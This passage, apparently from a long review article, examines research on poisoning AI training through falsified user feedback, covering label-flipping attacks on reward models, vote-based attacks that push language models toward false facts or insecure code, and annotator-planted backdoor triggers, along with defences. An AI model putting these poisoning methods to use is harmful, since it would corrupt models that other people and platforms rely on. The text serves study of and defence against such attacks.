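where $\mathrm{Cov}_{\min}$ is the lowest covariance between the two groups' weights in any round so far. If this is positive, the model does better than the real data. If it is negative, the right-hand side falls below the real data's average, and the lemma no longer guarantees that the model will be even as good as that. The proof drops a normalising factor, so, as with Lemma 3.3, the sign is more informative than the exact size.

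The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In the two-type example, suppose half of the training data is real, with equal amounts of A and B, and 40% of users are malicious. The lemma guarantees a long-run average weight of only about 1.2, which corresponds to 10% A. The actual share of A settles at 54%, slightly better than the 50% in the real data. The table shows how real data changes the outcome for different numbers of malicious users, again with very many candidates.

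| Malicious users | A's final share, no real data | A's final share, half real data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 68% |
| 20% | 100% | 62% |
| 40% | 70% | 54% |
| 60% | 30% | 46% |
| 80% | 0% | 38% |

Real data moves every result towards 50%. This prevents the worst outcomes for the target but also removes much of the gain that honest feedback would have produced. With 20% malicious users, the platform would have done better without real data, at least by this measure.

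Wei and Zhang found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They gave simulated users a ranking of the ten classes, from aeroplanes, scored 10, down to trucks, scored 1. They ran one of their attacks while mixing different proportions of real images into the training data. The real images brought the mix of classes back towards that of CIFAR-10 but did not move it towards the classes that users preferred. A model that produced all ten classes equally often would score 5.5 on average, compared with 10 for a model that produced only aeroplanes. In a simpler experiment with two-dimensional points, they falsified 50% of the comparisons. A large amount of real data again restored the original distribution without aligning the model with users' preferences.

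Wei and Zhang conclude that adding a limited amount of real data is not a sufficient defence. That is right if the target hoped to improve on its real data. But the attacker in their scenario wants to make the target's product worse, and real data limits how much worse it can get. How much this protects the target depends on the quality of the real data. A company that falls back on excellent photographs or carefully written answers loses much less than one that falls back on a random sample of the web.

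### When models train on one another's outputs

The results so far concern one model learning from itself. Zhang and colleagues study two models that each train on a mixture of real data, unselected synthetic outputs and outputs that users selected. Some of the synthetic data comes from the other model. They prove that the pair settles into a stable state if both models keep enough real data in their training. They then ask how this state changes if one model gets a little more user-selected data.

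Let $J$ be the average reward that users get from a model, and let $h$ be the share of user-selected data in that model's training. The effect of raising $h$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h}=\frac{1}{1-h}\,\nabla J\cdot(S\,g).$$

The vector $g$ is the direction in which the selected data alone would push the model's parameters, and $\nabla J$ is the direction that would raise users' reward fastest. The matrix $S$ describes how a push on one model changes the other, which then changes the first in turn. Because $S$ can shrink, enlarge or reverse the original push, more selected data may not help users even when $g$ and $\nabla J$ point in roughly the same direction.

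In the paper's example, a model that writes captions and a model that draws images feed each other. The captions have two numerical features, and users care only about the first. The selected captions shift the features by $(1,-1)$, which by itself is an improvement. But after the effect passes through the image model and back, the drop in the second feature lowers the first by 1.5. The first feature therefore changes by $1-1.5=-0.5$ overall, and the feedback makes the captions worse.

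This shows that a reversal is algebraically possible, but it is a weak example of one happening because, with the paper's numbers, the two models would not settle down. Each time influence passes from captions to images and back, one component of any deviation from the calculated steady state grows by a factor of about 1.64, so repeated retraining would drive the models away from that state.

The CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence, because the models' parameters and rewards did stabilise. It used two image models, one serving users who preferred warm colours and the other serving users who preferred cool colours. In each round, each model trained on 8,000 images, half of them real and half selected by users. Zhang and colleagues then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's training, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%. The extra images gave the warm model's users a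 better result when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In one setting where more of the data came from the cool model, the extra images lowered the warm model's reward.

The side effects on the cool model also depended on how much training data each model took from the other. When all of the cool model's selected training data came from the warm model, adding selected images to the warm model's training tended to make the cool model worse, but when less of it did, the cool model's reward could rise. When the two models were very strongly coupled, neither produced outputs that its users liked, and extra selection made little difference.

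Zhang and colleagues also tried two small language models, each with half a billion parameters. One summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained entirely on data from the other. Their rewards on their own tasks barely changed, but their rewards improved on the other task's texts, with each model scored by its own criteria. The test did not produce a reversal, but it showed that a standard evaluation can miss changes caused by training on another model's data. This is a worry for any platform that relies on one fixed test.

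The study includes no attackers, but its formula takes the push from selected data as given, so the selectors' motives don't matter. In principle, the effect of false feedback on one service could weaken, strengthen or even reverse as models learn from one another. An attacker would find this very hard to predict, because the calculation requires detailed knowledge of both models and the data they share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even a researcher with full access would struggle to estimate the matrices accurately for large models.

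### What the theory assumes

The lemmas assume that in every round, the new model exactly reproduces the distribution of its training data. Real models have limited capacity, train on finite samples and stop before they reach the best possible fit, and Wei and Zhang list this among their limitations. Sometimes these imperfections would help the target. If one kind of image makes up one in 100,000 selections, a training set of 25,000 images will usually contain none. The next model may then stop producing that kind of image, so malicious users could no longer bring it back by selecting it.

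Another assumption is that all genuine users share one fixed reward function and differ only by chance. In reality, some people want short answers and others want long ones. If a malicious user promotes long answers, some genuine users will favor them too, and the outcome depends on how the platform balances the two preferences.

As with the hearts at Meta, the equations count selections, not people. If malicious users hold 5% of accounts and click ten times as often as everyone else, they supply about 34% of the selections. A platform that gives each account equal influence would remove this advantage.

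The lemmas are about the average of $e^{r}$, which gives extra weight to outstanding outputs, whereas the experiments report the average of $r$. The two averages usually rise and fall together, but a model that produces a few excellent outputs and many poor ones could improve on one measure and decline on the other.

The proofs about interacting models also assume a bowl-shaped loss function with a single lowest point, and outputs that change only gradually as the parameters change. Large neural networks do not generally have such loss functions. Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as "stress tests and existence proofs". Under the most extreme colour preferences, their image models produced almost monochrome pictures.

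## How does an attacker decide which feedback to falsify?

An attacker who can make only a limited number of false choices has to pick them carefully. People who click at random do little lasting harm, because their choices are uncorrelated with real preferences. Wei and Zhang therefore treat choosing false labels as an optimization problem, in which the attacker looks for the labels that would most mislead a reward model if reversed.

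### From customers' choices to false labels

The attacking platform starts from the reward model $R$ that it has trained on its own customers' choices among the target's outputs. It then reverses some of those customers' preference labels and trains a second reward model, $\tilde R$, on the altered data. The aim is to find the set of reversals, within the limit of $\kappa n$ labels, that minimises

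$$\mathrm{Cov}_t\!\left(e^{R},e^{\tilde R}\right)+\alpha\,\mathrm{dist}(R,\tilde R).$$

The covariance is negative when $\tilde R$ tends to give high scores to outputs that genuine users dislike. The distance measures how far apart the two models' scores are on the target's current outputs, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. If $\alpha$ is very large, the attacker does best by reversing nothing. If $\alpha$ is zero, the attacker picks the most harmful reversals, however strange the resulting preferences look. Wei and Zhang include the distance to make the false feedback harder to spot, but they report neither the value of $\alpha$ nor the distances their attacks produced, so the experiments don't show how normal the altered preferences looked.

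The exponentials also magnify differences in score. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, where users' scores run from 10 for aeroplanes down to 1 for trucks, aeroplanes make up 63% of the total of $e^r$ if all ten classes are equally common. An attacker that minimises this covariance therefore has a strong reason to target users' favourite class, and much less reason to distort their preferences among the other classes.

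Wei and Zhang write that the altered data then guide the malicious users, but don't explain how. Presumably the users favour whatever $\tilde R$ scores highly, since the target will mostly show them new outputs rather than the pairs in the attacker's file.

The attacker has to repeat this process as the target retrains, because the covariance depends on what the model currently produces. Once the model has almost stopped drawing aeroplanes, for example, the attacker gains little from false comparisons that involve them. In each round, the attacker collects new outputs, asks its customers about them, updates $R$ and chooses a new set of reversals.

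### Why the best choice is hard to find

The problem is discrete, because the attacker either reverses a label or leaves it alone. It also has two levels, because the attacker can directly learn what a set of reversals does only by training a reward model on it. With 100 labels and 20 reversals, there are about $5\times10^{20}$ possible sets. If training took one second per set, trying them all would take 17 trillion years.

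The gradient method gets around the first difficulty by pretending that a label can be partly reversed. It handles the second by estimating how the trained reward model would respond to a small change in each label. Training stops where the loss, which measures how badly the model fits the labels, has a slope of zero. Changing a label tilts the loss, and the model's parameters $\tilde\theta$ move until the slope is zero again. The size of this movement is

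$$\frac{d\tilde\theta}{d\delta}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{d\nabla L}{d\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the labels, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which shows how firmly the data hold the parameters in place.

In the kettle example, 73 of 100 people preferred the short answer, and the best-fitting reward gap was about 1. The formula predicts that reversing one of those 73 labels shrinks the gap by $1/(100\times0.73\times0.27)$, or 0.051, close to the true figure of 0.050. For 23 reversals, it predicts a drop of 1.17, but the gap shrinks by only 0.99, to zero. Because the estimate is good only for small changes, the algorithm moves in small steps and retrains the reward model after each one. At the end, it fully reverses the $\kappa n$ labels with the largest partial changes. This last step can lose some of the benefit, because partial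 reversals that work well together may work less well as full ones. The computation also grows quickly with the size of the reward model, since $H$ has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

The attacker can avoid the repeated retraining in one special case. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO with a log-linear model, whose preferences between responses depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. In this model, reversing a label shifts the slope of the loss by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are. The attacker can therefore calculate each label's shift once and search for a few that add up to the total it wants. The search is still hard, and the shortcut doesn't carry over directly to large language models, because ordinary training changes their features too.

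### Two simple rules and a search

Wei and Zhang also tried two rules that need only one trained reward model. One reverses the pairs with the largest gap $|R(x)-R(z)|$, on the grounds that reversing a strong preference is more misleading than reversing a weak one. The other reverses the pairs with the largest $\max\{|R(x)|,|R(z)|\}$, which contain something users love or hate.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the reward model is accurate. With a budget of 20%, the gap rule reverses exactly the comparisons between classes six or more ranks apart, because these make up a fifth of all random pairs. Trucks then beat aeroplanes, although aeroplanes still beat automobiles. Each of the five best-liked classes wins against five of the other nine, and each of the five least-liked classes wins against four. A reward model trained on these labels would still score the better-liked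 half slightly higher, so falsifying 20% of the labels in this way is enough to erase most of the users' preferences but not to reverse them.

These reversals would also look odd, because under the Bradley-Terry model an honest user prefers a class six ranks lower only 0.25% of the time. The attack in *RLHFPoison* (2023), which makes language models write longer answers, instead starts by dropping the pairs with large reward gaps, because reversing them would noticeably change the loss of a clean reward model. From the remaining pairs, it picks those whose two responses differ most.

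The rule based on absolute scores has a different weakness, which is that adding 10 to every score can change which pairs it selects, even though the predicted choices stay the same. The rule concentrates on users' favourites if all scores are positive, but picks both favourites and least-liked outputs if the scores are centred on zero.

The last method searches over trade-offs between the covariance and the distance. It generates random sets of reversals, trains a reward model on each, and records both measures. A genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidates over many generations, then looks for sets that cannot be improved on one measure without worsening the other. From these, Wei and Zhang chose the set with the lowest sum of the two measures, which amounts to the original objective with $\alpha=1$. This search needs far more computing than the other methods because every candidate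 requires its own reward model.

### What the attacks did to image models

Wei and Zhang tested the attacks on diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures, and a reward model picked 25,000 of them for retraining. The attacker reversed 20% of the preference labels.

On CIFAR-10, honest selection led the model to draw more and more aeroplanes. Under the gradient attack, the average reward fell round after round, and the model ended up drawing mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least-liked classes. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the attack also kept lowering the reward, and a growing share of the model's images came from the 40 least-liked classes.

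Reversing a random 20% of the labels had very uneven results across three runs. In one the reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, in another it was still rising in the later rounds, and in the third it gradually fell. The fall is hard to explain by the false labels alone, because reversing a random fifth of comparisons should weaken every preference without reversing any. Chance in training probably had a large effect. The gradient attack did much more damage than the random run shown beside it, so careful selection seems to help the attacker, but three random runs are too few to say by how much.

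The different methods meet in a test that lasted only one round. A lower reward means a more effective attack.

| Method | Average reward after one round |
|---|---|
| Honest selection | 6.36 |
| Gradient, with different reward models for attacker and target | 5.65 |
| Gradient, with the same type of reward model for both | 5.60 |
| Largest reward gap | 5.60 |
| Largest absolute score | 5.56 |
| Search over trade-offs | 5.47 |

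If the starting model scored close to 5.5, the score for an even mix of the ten classes, honest selection raised the reward by 0.86, and the attacks removed between 83% and 103% of this gain. So after one round, the average reward was roughly what it would have been with no selection. The result for the gap rule fits the calculation above, in which the false labels nearly erase the preferences. A fully hostile selector could have lowered the average much further, to 3, by keeping only pictures from the five least-liked classes.

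In Wei and Zhang's table, the rule based on absolute scores beat both versions of the gradient attack, and the gap rule beat one and practically tied with the other. Only the trade-off search clearly outperformed these simple rules. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that the heuristic methods performed worse than the gradient methods, as reflected in higher average rewards. In an appendix, they describe the heuristic as having the lower average reward, and add that it left a surprisingly large share of automobiles, the users' second favourite.

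Even that ranking is uncertain, because the table gives one result per method and doesn't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. Sampling error is only about 0.01 if each average covers 50,000 pictures, but it doesn't include that variation. The table also leaves out random reversals, so it can't show how much of the one-round effect came from choosing labels well.

### How much of the selection the attacker controlled

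In the attacked runs, a reward model trained on the attacker's altered labels selected every picture for the target model, while the honest runs used one trained on the true labels (Algorithm 2, in the appendix to Wei and Zhang's paper). The attacked runs therefore included no choices from genuine users, which would dilute the malicious ones in the crowd that the lemmas describe.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker's best reward model had made only a fifth of the selections, and the honest one had made the rest. The average reward after one round would be about

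$$0.8\times6.36+0.2\times5.47=6.18,$$

well above 5.5, so the model would still have improved. Malicious users could do better than that by ignoring the reward model and simply picking trucks. If every one of their selections were a truck, the average would fall to 5.29. But if a service shows four random pictures at a time, only 34% of screens would contain a truck when the ten classes are equally common.

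Wei and Zhang conclude in a summary for general readers that "even small, targeted manipulations can gradually misdirect a model". They did gradually misdirect their image models, but they reversed a fifth of the labels to do it, which is not very small. They report no test with a smaller share.

The labels were also unusually clean. According to the main text, Wei and Zhang drew them at random with the Bradley-Terry model, but in Algorithm 2 the picture with the higher reward always wins. If the draws had been random and the classes equally common, about 9% of the labels comparing pictures from different classes would have contradicted the ranking even without an attack. A real attacker would have to learn people's preferences from data with this kind of noise, and often much more of it.

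### Promoting or demoting one kind of output

An attacker with a narrower aim needs far fewer false labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study an attacker that wants a reward model to score one chosen output above or below nearly all others. The attacker reverses labels in a fixed dataset, and the victim trains on the result once. One possible motive they mention is that a firm in a concentrated market wants to make a competitor's product look less popular.

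Wu and colleagues use a gradient method that closely resembles Wei and Zhang's later one. Because the attacker doesn't know the random starting point of the victim's training, Wu and colleagues calculate the attack for several random starting points and average the results. In simulated robot control, this worked much better than an earlier technique, which started from a single pre-trained model and almost always failed.

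Another, simpler method is called rank-by-distance. To promote an output, the attacker reverses the comparisons in which the most similar items lost, and to demote one, it reverses those in which similar items won. The attacker can measure similarity using the raw data, a neural network's internal representation of it, or the predicted reward.

Wu and colleagues tried to promote the outputs that the clean reward model scored lowest, which is a hard task. They measured success by how often the poisoned reward model ranked the chosen output above others.

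| Task | Labels reversed | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon product reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon product reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The most striking result is for the chatbot, where 0.3% of the dataset's roughly 30,000 pairs of answers is around 90 labels. Wu and colleagues explain that the data contain a limited set of prompts and many identical answers, so a few reversals can change nearly everything the reward model learns about one answer. People ask a live chatbot a much wider range of questions, so the same number of false votes there would probably achieve less. Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only once because training was expensive.

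The effect carried over to the chatbot. Wu and colleagues picked a response that the chatbot normally chose less than 1% of the time, then trained the chatbot through RLHF with the poisoned reward model. After training, it chose that response 93% of the time when 1% of labels were reversed, and 99% when 5% were.

Gradient-based attacks did better for the simulated robots, while rank-by-distance did better for Amazon reviews when the reward model was a neural network. For the chatbot, whose reward model was built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, only rank-by-distance was feasible. A competitor wouldn't need sophisticated mathematics for the most worrying of these attacks. It also wouldn't need complete information, since the robot attacks worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the reward model's design, and success fell fairly slowly as the attacker saw less of the data.

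Wu and colleagues tested four defences. Spectral outlier detection and Meta-Sift look for anomalous examples and remove them before training. The third defence trains a reward model, removes the examples that fit it worst, and trains again. The researchers used their knowledge of the attack budget to help this defence, removing one and a half times as many examples as the attacker had reversed. The fourth, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and corrects for it statistically. ALIBI was usually the most effective. With 10% of the Amazon labels reversed, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. But it failed completely for the chatbot, as did the other two defences they tried there. They didn't test Meta-Sift on the chatbot because it needed too much computation at that scale.

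Overall accuracy hardly fell in most of these attacks, so a company that checked only whether its reward model still predicted most preferences would have missed them. An attacker that cares about one answer can leave nearly everything else unchanged, whereas Wei and Zhang's attacker wants to change preferences broadly and has to restrain the attack to avoid notice.

Feedback is also easier to corrupt when few people label it. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the collection they drew on, so four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. They recommend spreading the work over many more people and taking a majority vote on each comparison.

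### How realistic the assumptions are

Several of Wei and Zhang's assumptions favour the attacker. They assume that the attacker's customers resemble the target's, and their experiments go further by using one reward function both to label the attacker's data and to define what the target's users want. The attacker therefore makes no errors from studying people with different tastes. Wu and colleagues' tests with partial data don't measure the effect of such errors either, because they hide some of the comparisons without changing anyone's tastes.

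In the experiments, every reversal also takes effect. If a real attacker planned to reverse 20% of the labels and the target discarded half of its false choices, only 10% would get through, and these are unlikely to be the 10% the attacker would have chosen if it had known the limit. The experiments provide little evidence of how well a carefully chosen set survives such losses.

The simulated preferences are simple. On CIFAR-10, how much a user likes a picture depends only on its class, which a VGG11 image classifier assigns. The reward models also build on a pretrained VGG11 network, so they start with features that separate the classes well and need to learn little more than one score for each of the ten classes. On CIFAR-100, the preferences follow an alphabetical list, so users like beavers best and tractors least. Real users might care about a picture's composition or whether it matches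 their request, and those preferences would be harder to learn and probably harder to corrupt predictably.

CIFAR pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the models that generate them are tiny by current standards. Larger models could be easier or harder to mislead, but the computation an attack needs clearly changes with size. Wu and colleagues needed about five hours for a single attack on the Amazon reviews with an approximate version of the gradient method, and about 12 hours for one of the Atari attacks. The trade-off search, the most effective method in Wei and Zhang's table, would need an especially large amount of computation with a large reward model, because it trains a new one for every candidate set of labels.

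## What can malicious ratings do to a language model?

Wei and Zhang tested their attack on image generators. Hillel and colleagues ran the fullest test of what an ordinary account can do to a chatbot. Their malicious user could only write prompts and vote on the responses. These votes made a small language model write insecure code. They also made it favour invented facts and false news in a multiple-choice test, but the model mostly didn't repeat those falsehoods when it answered in its own words.

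### How a vote can strengthen a rare answer

Votes can only reinforce what a model already produces, so the attacker must first get the model to give the false answer. But an upvote would change nothing if the model always gave that answer. Hillel and colleagues therefore use prompts that lead the model to give the true and the false answer about equally often, and the attacker upvotes only the false one.

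A simplified calculation shows why an even split works best. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the false answer to the attacker's prompt, and write $p$ as $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is a number that training can raise or lower. At the start of training, an upvote on the false answer raises $s$ by an amount proportional to $1-p$. The attacker gets the chance to cast that vote with probability $p$, so the average effect of one prompt is proportional to

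$$p(1-p).$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half. If the false answer appears only 1% of the time, each prompt has about a twenty-fifth of the effect. Downvoting the true answer gives the same product, since the true answer appears with probability $1-p$ and the downvote raises $s$ in proportion to $p$.

The attacker's prompt must also resemble the questions that genuine users will later ask. Those users won't type the same prompt, so the attack succeeds only if the model applies what it learned from the attacker's prompt to their questions.

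Getting the even split was easy. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of 150 attempts, and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, gave it in 47% and 68%. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only in this step and did not train it on votes. Its result shows that a much stronger model will also produce the text an attacker wants to reward, but doesn't show that the votes would change that model.

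The model writes the response, but the falsehood comes from the attacker's prompt, so the platform's logs would contain it in the attacker's own words. This makes the attack easier to trace than Wei and Zhang's.

### Choosing between two answers

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 (10%) of which were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. A program, rather than real users, gave each response an upvote or a downvote as it assembled the dataset.

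The team tried to plant claims about imaginary animals and false but plausible financial news, such as a sudden stock market crash. They also tried to plant code that fetches data from a website without checking the site's security certificate, which could let someone intercept the connection.

They then gave the model a multiple-choice test, in which they showed it a true and a false statement, or a secure and an insecure piece of code, and recorded which it favoured. They also gave it an open-ended test, in which they asked ordinary questions and the model wrote its own answers. They used GPT-4o to judge those answers and checked the code directly for the security flaw. For comparison, they inserted finished false examples straight into the training data, which no ordinary user could do.

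| Planted content | Attacker's method | Chosen in multiple-choice test | Appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Votes | 51% | Mostly absent |
| Invented animals | Votes, with the target question in the prompt | 65% | Mostly absent |
| Invented animals | Direct insertion | 97% | 93% |
| False financial news | Votes | 80.7% | Mostly absent |
| Insecure code | Votes | 53% | 60% |

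Before the attack, the model chose the claims about invented animals only 5% of the time, so both vote-based attacks had a large effect. But a model that guesses between two answers scores 50%, so the first attack removed the model's preference for the truth but gave it little preference for the falsehood. Adding the target question to the attacker's prompt pushed the model clearly above 50%, probably because this linked the question to the false answer more directly.

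The figure for financial news overstates the effect of the votes, because the unpoisoned model already chose the false news 34% of the time. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of small models to make things up about finance. The votes added about 47 percentage points. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

The model's preference for insecure code reached 53%, which is again close to chance. That is still bad for a coding assistant, which should strongly prefer secure code.

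None of this changed the model's scores much on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning. After direct insertion, for instance, it scored 62.9%, down from 63.2% before training. The damage would not have shown up on a general test, as was also the case with Wu and colleagues' attacks.

### Answering in its own words

The last column of the table matters more than the one before it because people mostly ask chatbots open questions. For insecure code, the attack worked at least as well in this test. 60% of the model's solutions contained the flaw after it was trained on 200 poisoned examples. This result is the strongest evidence that ordinary feedback can teach a language model harmful behavior.

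The attack mostly failed to get invented facts and false news into the model's answers. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, the model went back to its usual answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that more poisoned feedback would eventually override the model's earlier knowledge. That may be true, but one run is weak evidence, and a sensible company would not let one attacker supply half of its feedback.

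KTO can clearly teach a 7-billion-parameter model new falsehoods, because direct insertion produced them in 93% of open-ended answers. It is harder to make a falsehood learned from the attacker's odd prompt carry over to ordinary questions. The multiple-choice test partly hides this difficulty because it shows the model a true and a false statement, much as the attack does. Choosing the false one requires less generalization than bringing it up unprompted.

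Promoting insecure code doesn't face the same obstacle. The model had presumably seen plenty of code without certificate checks before the attack, so the votes only had to make an existing pattern more common. Hillel and colleagues similarly argue that it is easier to strengthen something a model can already do than to make it reject what it has learned and accept something new. If they are right, a malicious user is more likely to succeed in reinforcing sloppy practices than in planting made-up facts. But they tested only one security flaw, and the results might differ for others.

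The two tests also used different training settings. For open-ended answers, the team cut the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) to a fifth of its usual value and went through the data three times instead of once, partly to stop the model from collapsing. The settings behind the multiple-choice results may therefore have damaged the model's ability to write freely, which a company would surely notice before release. TinyMMLU might not reveal such damage because it is also a multiple-choice test. Still, direct insertion worked well in open-ended answers, so the gentler settings probably aren't the main reason the false facts failed to appear.

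### A weaker result with DPO

Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animals experiment with DPO, using the same 2,000 examples and 10% poisoning ratio. They report 11% for the multiple-choice test and 5% for open-ended answers, and call the effect comparable to KTO's.

In the multiple-choice test, the attack appears to have worked much less well with DPO than with KTO. The paper's wording leaves unclear whether the model trained with DPO chose the falsehood 11% of the time or 11 percentage points more often than before. The starting rate was 5%, so the final rate was either 11% or about 16%, compared with 51% and 65% for KTO. In open-ended answers, the attack did slightly better with DPO, at 5%, than with KTO, where it failed almost completely at this size. The experiment shows that the attack doesn't depend entirely on KTO, but a company that trains with DPO seems to run a much smaller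 risk from it.

DPO also gave weak results in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), even though the attacker supplied complete preference pairs. The attack aimed to make a model express an unsolicited negative view of artificial intelligence whenever the subject came up. In the poisoned pairs, which made up ten percent of all pairs, the preferred response contained such a view and the rejected one gave similar information without it.

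| Model | Poisoned pairs on which it favoured the attacker's response, before and after | New answers with the negative view, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Both models learned the attacker's preference almost perfectly but rarely showed it in new answers, possibly because DPO trains only the gap between two responses. Attacks on ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the poisoned responses, succeeded 82% to 100% of the time with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, although on other tasks and models. The experiment trained each model only once, so the figures could easily change if it were repeated.

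DPO is not always this resistant. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. After DPO on poisoned pairs, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 79.8% of the time on one task. In a longer run with 8% of the data poisoned, the effect was already strong on two of the three tasks after the second of five passes through the data, and further training didn't remove it. The difference may come from the task, since a short answer about a picture leaves a model less room to avoid the planted response than an open discussion does. Whatever the reason, a company shouldn't treat its use of DPO as a defence.

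### Hidden triggers planted by annotators

Some of the older work on poisoned feedback gives the attacker almost the same powers as a malicious user. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assume a dishonest annotator who writes prompts and picks the better of two responses but can't write the responses. The annotator asks for something harmful, adds a secret word to the prompt, and marks the more harmful response as better. The goal is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model respond harmfully when a prompt includes the secret word but safely otherwise.

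Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion parameters. When the secret word was present, the model's accuracy at identifying the safer response fell from 73% to 42.5%. On ordinary prompts, its accuracy stayed at about 74%.

Corrupting the chatbot trained on that reward model was much harder. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. During this training, the chatbot writes its own responses, and the reward model can reinforce a harmful one only if the chatbot happens to produce it, which the annotator can't control. Hillel and colleagues get around the same obstacle with prompts that make the false answer appear about half the time.

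A 3% share was enough if the chatbot trained for twice as long, or if the attacker focused on one harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr still describe RLHF as "surprisingly robust" and suspect that 5% is impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed, in the attacker's favour, that the company reuses the annotator's prompts in the second stage of training and that nobody checks the labels.

A hidden trigger is of limited use to a competitor, because genuine users will never type the secret word and so won't notice a worse product. The competitor could use the trigger to embarrass its rival by showing the public that the rival's safety training fails. To drive customers away, however, it would need to make the model worse in ways they will notice.

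### Choosing labels from the inside

An attacker who can read the target's dataset may need far fewer false labels. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this on DPO with the same preference data and a similar trigger. They first trained a clean model, then used it to find the pairs with the largest gap between the two responses, measured by the gap DPO is designed to widen, and reversed the labels of those pairs. This resembles Wei and Zhang's rule of reversing the pairs with the largest reward gap.

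Choosing the pairs this way cut the number of false labels needed for the same effect to about an eighth. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 0.5% of the pairs chosen this way and poisoned, and 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random. But when Rando and Tramèr poisoned their reward models, picking the most clear-cut examples worked about as well as picking at random. Careful selection seems to help much more against some training methods than others.

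Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested attacks without a trigger, which are more relevant to general sabotage. They had to reverse 25% of the labels to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. These attacks are harder because false labels on ordinary prompts have to compete with all the honest ones, whereas a trigger gives the model a simple pattern to associate with the bad behaviour.

A competitor would also struggle to choose the right pairs without access to the target model. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which shared 22% of theirs with each other. An attacker who chose pairs using its own model would therefore mostly falsify the wrong labels for the target. Wu and colleagues had more success attacking simulated robots without knowing the reward model's design, but this may be harder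 with language models.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, examined the reward model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a neural network's activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. From 16,384 features they picked 32 related to safety, such as one that responds to harmful or discriminatory content. They then found the pairs that taught safety most strongly according to these features, reversed their labels, and trained a new reward model.

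The table shows their results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 pairs. The safety and chat scores come from RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Guessing would score about 50.

| Labels reversed | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
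| Pairs with the largest reward gap | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Pairs that teach safety most strongly | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing about 500 well-chosen labels cut the safety score by 8 points and left the chat score intact. Reversing ten times as many labels at random cut the safety score by only 1 point, and a careless malicious crowd would probably supply something closer to these random labels.

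The third row is closer to a competitor's aim of making the whole product worse. With 5% of the labels reversed, the reward model became almost useless at telling good chat responses from bad ones. The effect is stronger than one would expect from Wei and Zhang's image experiments, where the same rule erased most of the users' preferences after reversing 20% of the labels. However, the training data in *SAFER* were mostly about safety, so the ability to judge ordinary chat may have been easier to lose. Shi and colleagues also tested only the reward models, without training a chatbot on them.

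All of these methods reverse labels already in the target's dataset, whereas a malicious user can only add new ones. To get the same effect, the user would need equally informative comparisons, but the service decides which responses to show. Honest labels on similar comparisons could also cancel the false ones.

### Writing the responses as well

The remaining attackers write the responses themselves. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a language model mention a chosen company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably. Their six targets included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Shell. They suggest a marketing team might use such an attack to spread praise for its own products or criticism of its competitors'. Such criticism would harm a rival's reputation through someone else's model, whereas the attacks discussed so far harm the rival's model itself.

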